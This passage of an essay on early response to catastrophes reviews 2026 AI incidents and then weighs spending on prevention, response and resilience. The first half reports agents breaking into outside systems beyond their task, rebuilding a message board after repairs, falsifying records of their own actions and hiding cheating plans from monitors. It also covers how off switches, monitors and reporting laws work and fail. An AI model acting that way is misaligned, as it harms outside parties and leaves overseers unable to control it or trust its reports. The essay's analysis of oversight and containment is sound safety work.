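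Detection was therefore much faster than in July, and nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had started looking. But the monitoring was worse than the 15-minute figure implies. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found other cases whose seriousness its monitors had underrated. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, reviewers had sometimes assumed that it had also failed to get out.

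OpenAI abandoned the model involved and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without live internet access. Agents now practise on a stored copy of the web. OpenAI had at first kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, and set AI agents to look for weaknesses in them. The agents found weaknesses in almost every connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

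In November OpenAI introduced a central off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that every research job that uses a model must connect to this system, which can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system fails, the output also stops. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to stored permissions that take time to expire, and says OpenAI is trying to cut it to zero.

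A faster halt would make little difference while people take much longer to decide. With an alert after 15 minutes, a decision after the full 30 minutes and a halt after 35 seconds, an agent would be outside its limits for about 46 minutes. Removing the 35 seconds would shorten this by only about 1%. The larger benefit of Control Room is that it does not rely on each research job to stop itself, the method that failed in September.

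The switch stops the model, but other parts of a halted research job can keep running without it, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. The switch also could not stop a copy of the model on someone else's computers. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the switch, or said how often it has used it and how many of those uses were false alarms.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out how these measures fit together. During training, when the company knows least about how a model behaves, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. The company relies more on the model's own good behaviour as it gives the model access to employees' computers and then to the public. The model must pass a safety review before each step.

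### Which premises hold for AI

Stopping an AI problem does seem to take much more work later. In late May, OpenAI might have needed only to pause a training run and investigate. By the autumn, it had halted its most advanced work twice, rebuilt much of its research security and notified dozens of outside organisations about what its agents had done to their systems. The difference would be far greater for a model that had spread beyond its developer.

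Early warning signs were plentiful in 2026, partly because agents wrote out their plans in mostly ordinary language. We cannot count on them continuing to do so. METR found agents working on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

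Acting on weak signs is easy to justify while the action is small. Suppose pausing an evaluation wastes $10,000 of computing time and a break-in would cost $50 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 5,000 is real. Staff time may be a tighter limit. If 50,000 agents run each day and the monitors wrongly flag one in 1,000, checking the 50 false alarms for half an hour each takes 25 hours of work a day. Shutting down a country's data centres is much harder to justify on weak signs, because doing so on a false alarm would cause enormous harm.

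It is less clear that the people in charge will act in time. OpenAI's delay fell from 22 days to two and a half hours, but that is still five times the limit it had set for severe alerts. The company also has commercial reasons to keep going, as both it and its rival Anthropic are preparing to list on the stock market.

The means of response are the weakest point. In July, agents could read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, among other secrets, so a more hostile system might have tried to disable it. Accountability also depends heavily on the company's goodwill. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand unredacted records, but OpenAI set the scope of their work, which excluded the company's own investigation and planned fixes. METR also admits it was conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

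### The warning-shot debate

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". Some people argue that such events will make AI safer because limited harm will persuade companies and governments to act before anything worse happens. Events in the months after July give this argument considerable support. OpenAI's reaction to the September escape was broader than its reaction in August, although the agent had done little more than question a chatbot. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, Anthropic's disclosures led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

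OpenAI also cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the cancellation and a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

However, the warnings in May and June changed little until the agents had harmed another company. The strongest reaction came from the company that most needed to explain what had happened. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards were good enough to continue without a pause. That may have been correct, but it means the incident did not establish a common rule about when to stop.

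Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument implies the opposite prediction, that people will explain such incidents away. Some did dispute what the break-in meant. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the word "rogue", arguing that the agents were doing a task OpenAI had given them, with a faulty reward for success.

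Khlaaf has a point about the cause, since OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. But the problem is no less dangerous for that, because a faulty reward led hundreds of agents to attack a company unrelated to their task. Some wrote that the attack was outside their instructions and joined anyway, while others refused. The dispute was mostly about what to fix, and it does not seem to have delayed the fixes.

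A third view is that the first serious failure may leave no second chance. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The risk depends on how many limited failures occur for each catastrophic one. If there are 20, in random order, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is one in 21, or about 5%. If societies need three warnings before they act, the chance of a catastrophe before the third warning is about 14%. With only two limited failures for each catastrophe, these figures rise to 33% and 70%.

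The 2026 incidents suggest that limited failures are common with today's models, but a larger share of failures could be serious as models improve. A more capable model might fail less often but do more damage when it does. It might also be better at hiding small failures, and careless fixes could encourage it to hide them. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to leave the plans out and often went on cheating. Fewer incidents could therefore mean that models have become safer or harder to catch.

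### Plans for a larger emergency

OpenAI's measures would do little against a system that had spread beyond the company's computers. Gruetzemacher's plan for that situation depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, such as a runaway interaction among trading systems, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Against a system that is trying to evade control, he recommends increasingly severe measures. Officials would authorise each one and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

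| Severity | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: up to one data centre | Automatic off switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing up national networks | Disconnecting networks, cutting off computing power |
| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

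Circuit breakers are politically easier to introduce because stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them. Gruetzemacher advises against automatic triggers for most Class 2 measures, since a false alarm could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people. He also wants breakers to leave systems disconnected if the breakers themselves fail, which is how OpenAI designed Control Room.

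The July incident shows that it can be hard to tell an accidental emergency from an adversarial one. It looks accidental because the agents had no evident plan to escape human control. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental cases because breaking the connection between the systems should stop the trouble. But when OpenAI's repairs erased the message board, the agents built another one, much as an adversary would. Officials may not know in the first hours which kind of emergency they face, so it would be safer to treat one that seems accidental as adversarial until the problem has stayed away for some time after a reset.

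Gruetzemacher covers that risk in a later step, *threat neutralisation*, in which officials remove the threat before they relax containment. Removing an AI model could be very hard, because it might leave dormant copies of itself on ordinary people's devices.

Governments could also plan around the abilities they would need in any AI emergency. They would need to hear about it quickly, check the facts with their own experts, order a data centre to disconnect, and reach the right people at other companies and in other countries. With this approach, they would not have to guess the scenario, and they could test each ability separately. Gruetzemacher describes a 2025 framework from the research organisation RAND with a similar emphasis on readiness and coordination. Such lists do not specify when to use each power, so governments would still need to define triggers.

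The 2026 record on the first of those abilities is poor. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on drug spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. The agent saw no individual's personal data, but the government couldn't respond to the intrusion until it knew about it.

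Each company's safety policy mainly covers its own models and systems, which leaves a gap when an incident involves more than one company. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and OpenAI could stop the agents, but it took days to connect the two. A shared emergency contact list and a standard way to mark an agent's traffic with its developer's name might have cut this to hours. The planned standards body could set up both, but companies would also have to agree on what would make them all pause.

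China approaches the problem through its general system for managing emergencies. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders that AI needed technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required most network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. An existing chain of command saves time in an emergency, but it works less well if people are afraid to report bad news, as the reprimand of Li Wenliang in Wuhan showed.

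Most of the more drastic measures exist only as proposals. OpenAI has stopped its own runs in real incidents, and its agents regularly test whether its isolation holds. Governments have held discussion exercises, including one that the American cybersecurity agency CISA ran with AI companies in 2024. These exercises can show who would call whom, but not whether a data centre would disconnect or how a hospital would cope. No government has publicly tested a national shutdown of AI systems, and an international shutdown would require agreements that do not exist.

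### Incident-reporting laws

The European Union and California require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the European and Californian laws. The EU's AI Act requires only that companies report "without undue delay". The deadlines in the table come from the Act's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply.

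| Place | What companies must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| EU | A death | 10 days |
| EU | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
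| New York, from 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July incident might qualify under the deception provision because ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, but this is arguable.

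Europe's rules have a different gap because they mainly cover models that companies have put on the market, and an unreleased model carried out most of the July breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that the reporting duty may not apply to that model. This matters because the most capable models are usually unreleased. California goes further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

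All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or concludes that one has occurred. They can shorten the time it takes to tell others, but not the time it takes to detect the incident, so none of them would have shortened the 54 days that OpenAI took to discover the Australian intrusion. A deadline that starts at discovery could even discourage a company from looking hard for incidents, unless the law also requires the company to monitor its models and keep records that others can inspect.

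A quick report also gives little information about why a model misbehaved. METR wants independent researchers to trace the behaviour to the training that produced it and judge whether the developer's remedy will work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower investigation first so that others can learn the basic facts sooner.

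## How much to spend on early response rather than prevention or resilience

Money for early response could instead go towards preventing catastrophes or helping people survive them. Even when early response is well worth its cost, the next million pounds might do more good if spent on better laboratory safety or larger food stores.

### Multiplying three chances

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare the options with a formula for the chance p that a given risk causes human extinction by some date:

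p = c × g × e

The chance of extinction, p, is c × g × e, where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. Prevention lowers c, response lowers g and resilience lowers e. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, then p = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. Halving any one of the three halves p to one in 2,000.

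The relevant comparison is therefore the cost of halving each factor. Comparing percentage points would be misleading because, in this example, taking five points off c halves the risk, taking five points off g cuts it by a quarter, and taking five points off e eliminates it.

Each further halving usually costs more, because the cheapest measures come first. Suppose the first halving of each factor costs $1 billion and the second costs $2 billion. Spending $3 billion on response alone would halve g twice and cut p to a quarter, while spending $1 billion on each factor would cut p to an eighth. But if the first halving of c and of e each cost $5 billion, a government with only $3 billion should spend it all on response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend spreading the money across all three layers only when the budget is large.

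Early response can matter more than other efforts when governments have neglected it and cheap improvements remain. That may be true of epidemics, but it has to be shown separately for each risk. If a large asteroid hits Earth, the catastrophe is almost certain to become global, so g is close to 100% and very hard to halve. It makes more sense to spend on deflection, which lowers c, and on food supplies, which lower e. Telescopes are still worth having because deflection depends on early detection.

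The formula can also make response look better than it is. Suppose that one in ten global catastrophes has a 50% chance of causing extinction and the other nine have none, so that e is 5% on average. If better response halves g by stopping only the milder kind, e rises to 10% for the catastrophes that remain, and p does not change. This could easily happen with epidemics, since a virus that spreads for weeks before causing symptoms is harder to contain and more dangerous. Anyone who funds response to reduce the risk of extinction should test it against the worst cases.

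A measure can also help one layer of defence while harming another. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, traffic restrictions during a pandemic slow the virus but might also slow research on a treatment.

### If the aim is to save lives

The three factors are equally important only for avoiding extinction. Suppose a catastrophe kills 10 million people if responders contain it, two billion if it becomes global but humanity survives, and eight billion if it causes extinction. With the same chances as before, it kills about 47 million people on average.

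| Factor halved | Chance of extinction | Average deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| c (prevention) | 1 in 2,000 | 23.4 million |
| g (response) | 1 in 2,000 | 22.9 million |
| e (resilience) | 1 in 2,000 | 3.0 million |

Halving e saves far fewer lives because it helps only in the rare cases that would have ended in extinction. The table leaves out the lives that some resilience measures, such as food stores, would also save in lesser catastrophes. Prevention and response save almost the same number of lives here, but prevention saves more when a contained catastrophe still kills many people. If a contained catastrophe killed 200 million people, halving c would avoid 31 million deaths on average and halving g would avoid 21 million.

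Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of charitable work, argues on similar grounds for spending more on prevention than on response, and more on response than on resilience. Grilo assumes that saving a life matters more in a worse catastrophe, because the survivors may be needed for recovery. But worse catastrophes are much less likely, and Grilo expects this to outweigh the extra value of each life saved.

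Cotton-Barratt replied that the paper was only about extinction, and agreed that society should lean towards response and especially prevention because it also has other aims. He was less convinced by Grilo's method, which infers long-term effects from changes in population without analysing extinction directly. The method matters because a modest change in the assumed value of survivors could reverse the ranking.

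### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues that people cannot manage threats to humanity's survival in the usual way, by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience. He calls this approach "unworkable" because humanity might not survive the first failure. He wants people to anticipate new threats and pay for preventive action before any harm occurs.

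A success rate that would be excellent for ordinary epidemics could be disastrous for a virus capable of killing everyone. If responders stop 99% of such outbreaks and ten occur in a century, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%.

But people can respond to a catastrophe without having lived through a complete one. Even a virus capable of killing everyone would probably infect a few people first, and health workers could isolate them. They can also practise on ordinary outbreaks, as the Epidemic Intelligence Service does. Funding laboratories and response teams before the first patient falls ill is the kind of foresight Bostrom wants, although it doesn't require knowing which disease will come.

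Bostrom accepts that milder events can help people judge some threats, as smaller meteors help them estimate the chance of a large impact, but says that most of the serious risks have no such precedent. The AI incidents of 2026 may now be a precedent for AI. However, OpenAI could still switch its agents off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how people would cope with a system they could not stop.

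His objection remains strong where the first visible damage is already too great to contain. This might be true of a mistaken nuclear launch, a virus with a very long incubation period, or an AI system that behaved well until it could resist correction. Early response can add little in such cases unless people find something to act on before the damage starts.

### Preparing years ahead or acting in the crisis

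Preparation can also come too early. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this problem *nearsightedness*, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he imagines someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety, then learns that another danger was more urgent or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. He thinks specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later.

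Other work is worth more when it starts early. People who learn a skill early have longer to use it, and an organisation heading in the wrong direction wastes less if it changes course soon. Recruitment can compound, so Ord thinks an early hour of it could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some projects have stages that must be done in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so hiring more people at the last minute cannot speed them up much.

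These considerations favour preparing general abilities long before a crisis and leaving many details until later. Congo's Ebola vaccine was ready for the outbreak in Bulape but might not have worked in Ituri, whereas a laboratory able to sequence any virus would have been useful in both places.

Ord was writing about risks he thought were mostly decades away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds a reason to prepare directly for dangers that might come soon: people will have done less work on them by the time they arrive. He assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total effort. An extra month of work then raises that chance by a tenth as much for a problem that will receive ten times as much work.

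He applied this to safety work for human-level AI, comparing a scenario in which it arrives within 20 years (S) with one in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now (L). The relative value of an extra unit of work is

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

where p is the probability of the scenario, n measures how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work it will receive. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio, and the medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Work on the early scenario was thus about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

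A second model, which assumes that work done now attracts more work later, gives a ratio of 0.66, making work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. The colleagues' estimates also differed so widely that the first model's ratio ranges from 0.12, when their lowest estimates are combined, to 153, when their highest are. The models therefore cannot show how to divide a budget, but they do show that a danger that is unlikely to come soon can still deserve direct preparation now.

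Forecasts have since moved towards the early scenario. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord notes that the average forecast for human-level AI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five over a five-year period. His own 80% range for AI that transforms the world runs from three years to 100, so he recommends a mix of quick and slow projects. He warns that anyone who waits for certainty will be left with only the bluntest responses.

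Jan Kulveit argues for also being ready to act during the crisis itself. *Hinges and crises* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022) suggests that a few eventful months may shape the future more than the quiet years around them. During a crisis, people can see the problem, and those in power are making decisions. Border closures and stay-at-home orders, for example, quickly went from unthinkable to official policy during Covid-19. Yet people concerned about the long-term future have mostly relied on slow work, such as books and basic research.

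Kulveit and Leech accept that the lessons of Covid-19 apply best to crises that are at least partly visible, last for weeks or longer and involve governments. One reader objects that an AI breakthrough might look from the outside like a few researchers writing code, with no crisis for anyone to join.

Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption about diminishing returns, if ten researchers study a danger beforehand and 10,000 study it during the emergency, an extra researcher adds about a thousandth as much during the emergency as beforehand. On Ord's guess, knowing better what to work on might make up for a factor of ten, but not a thousand. Someone who joins during the emergency can therefore achieve the most by doing useful work that the others have missed.

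*Sentinel Funding Memo* (Saul Munn, Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere, 2024) describes how VaccinateCA's volunteers called Californian pharmacies in 2021 to ask which had Covid-19 vaccine, then published the answers. Within days, the group's information was better than the state's. The group had not trained for an emergency, so people can sometimes improvise a useful response. But most of its members came from the technology industry and already had the necessary skills, and their work was useful only because others had developed and delivered a vaccine.

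Legal permission and trust are harder to improvise. The memo also describes Winfried Stöcker, a German doctor who developed his own Covid-19 vaccine in 2020 and later organised a vaccination drive, which the police stopped. The memo says his vaccine was probably worth using but admits this may be wrong. Stopping the drive was reasonable, since officials had no large trial to judge the vaccine by. An agreement made before the pandemic on how to test such vaccines quickly might have shown in time whether his was worth using.

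*Case for emergency response teams* therefore recommends registering a reserve team in several countries before an emergency and keeping a record of its contacts among officials and experts. People can do this without knowing what the emergency will be, but they cannot do much of it in the first week after one begins.

### A cost-benefit case for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess whether the United States should spend $400 billion over ten years on reducing the risk of global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people. The measures they list would cost about $320 billion in total.

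| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| American biodefence plans, including protective equipment and prototype vaccines | $176.4 billion |
| A national network to monitor water and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |

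They assume that the whole programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such an event would kill at least five in nine people, the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation. These values come from what people will pay to avoid small risks. For instance, if 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average.

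The lives saved are then worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits come after ten years. Discounting the benefits at 7% a year reduces them to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the argument does not depend on caring about distant generations.

The result depends most on the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many versions of the world that fit present evidence and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Their best guess is five in 1,000. With their other cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about one in 1,600, so it would fail the test at one in 5,000.

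They do not value early detection separately, although it accounts for more than a third of the listed costs. By the same method, the monitoring network would need about a 1 in 5,300 chance of preventing a global catastrophe to justify its $122 billion cost. It would work only if someone acted on its warnings, so some of the benefit would come from the vaccines and protective equipment elsewhere in the table. The Institute for Progress has proposed a smaller American system that would cost at most $100 million a year, roughly a hundredth as much, so it could pay for itself with a far smaller effect. Its results would also show whether a larger system was worth building.

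Shulman and Thornley make a more solid argument from ordinary pandemics, since it starts from an event that has actually happened. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has struck about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. The biological measures in the table cost about $30 billion a year, so they would narrowly pay for themselves if they prevented one such pandemic in five, even if they did nothing about larger catastrophes.

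The cost-benefit case is much weaker for refuges that would help civilisation recover. Shulman and Thornley point out that refuges do little for people alive today, and suggest that governments fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the distant future. Counting present lives favours prevention and response over this kind of resilience, as in the earlier table.

### Sentinel's estimate of its own impact

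Sentinel, a small forecasting organisation, estimated that with full funding it would reduce existential risk by 3.5 basis points, with a range from 0.4 to 11 (Sur and Sempere 2025). A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the central estimate is about a one in 2,900 chance that Sentinel would prevent an existential catastrophe.

To judge whether that is good value, they imagine having $20 billion to prevent a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, which comes to $20 million per basis point of risk. With a budget of $1.6 million, Sentinel would pay about $460,000 per basis point, or about one-fortieth as much.

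Sentinel's central estimate is hard to reconcile with Shulman and Thornley's figures. On their best guess, the American programme would cost $8 billion for each basis point of global catastrophe risk averted, more than 17,000 times Sentinel's figure. A small team may well find cheaper opportunities than a government. But Sentinel's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which should generally be harder to prevent than global catastrophe because fewer catastrophes are that severe. The size of the gap suggests that Sentinel's estimate is too optimistic, Shulman and Thornley's is too pessimistic, or both.

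Sentinel can have this effect only if several conditions hold. Munn, commenting on the 2024 memo, lists the main uncertainties as whether a catastrophe of a kind Sentinel could affect will come, whether Sentinel will foresee it, and whether it can then prevent or reduce it. The expected benefit is sensitive to each of these, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, a fifth of such catastrophes would give a few weeks' warning, and Sentinel would be the first to notice 30% of those. If its warning led someone to act one time in ten, and the action worked half the time, Sentinel would reduce existential risk by three basis points (0.03 percentage points). If the warning led someone to act only one time in 100, the reduction would be 0.3 basis points.

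Sur and Sempere admit that they may be too optimistic about their own project, but note that the estimate leaves out other benefits, such as helping readers make sense of the news. They also set their threshold as if every basis point were equally valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad gives a reason to doubt this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), where he argues that a high level of risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, surviving this one gains it only about five centuries on average, including this one, compared with about 100 if the risk is 1%. The argument matters much less if the danger is temporary, or if the aim is to protect people alive today.

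The largest problem is that the estimate assumes full funding, which Sentinel's response work did not have. Sur and Sempere say much of their impact depends on how people use their forecasts in an emergency. They wanted about $425,000 for an alert system, a head of emergency response, a fund that could pay out within 24 hours, and three drills. In the funding application *Forecasting global disasters*, Sempere explains that Sentinel had concentrated on forecasting because funders wanted it.

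Funders of climate projects seem to have the same preference. *Financing Early Warning Systems That Deliver and Endure*, by the Green Climate Fund's evaluators, found that spending on early warning favours forecasting technology over communicating warnings and preparing communities to act on them. Extra money usually does the most good at whichever stage fails more often. For Sentinel that is probably response, and the three drills would cost only $45,000.
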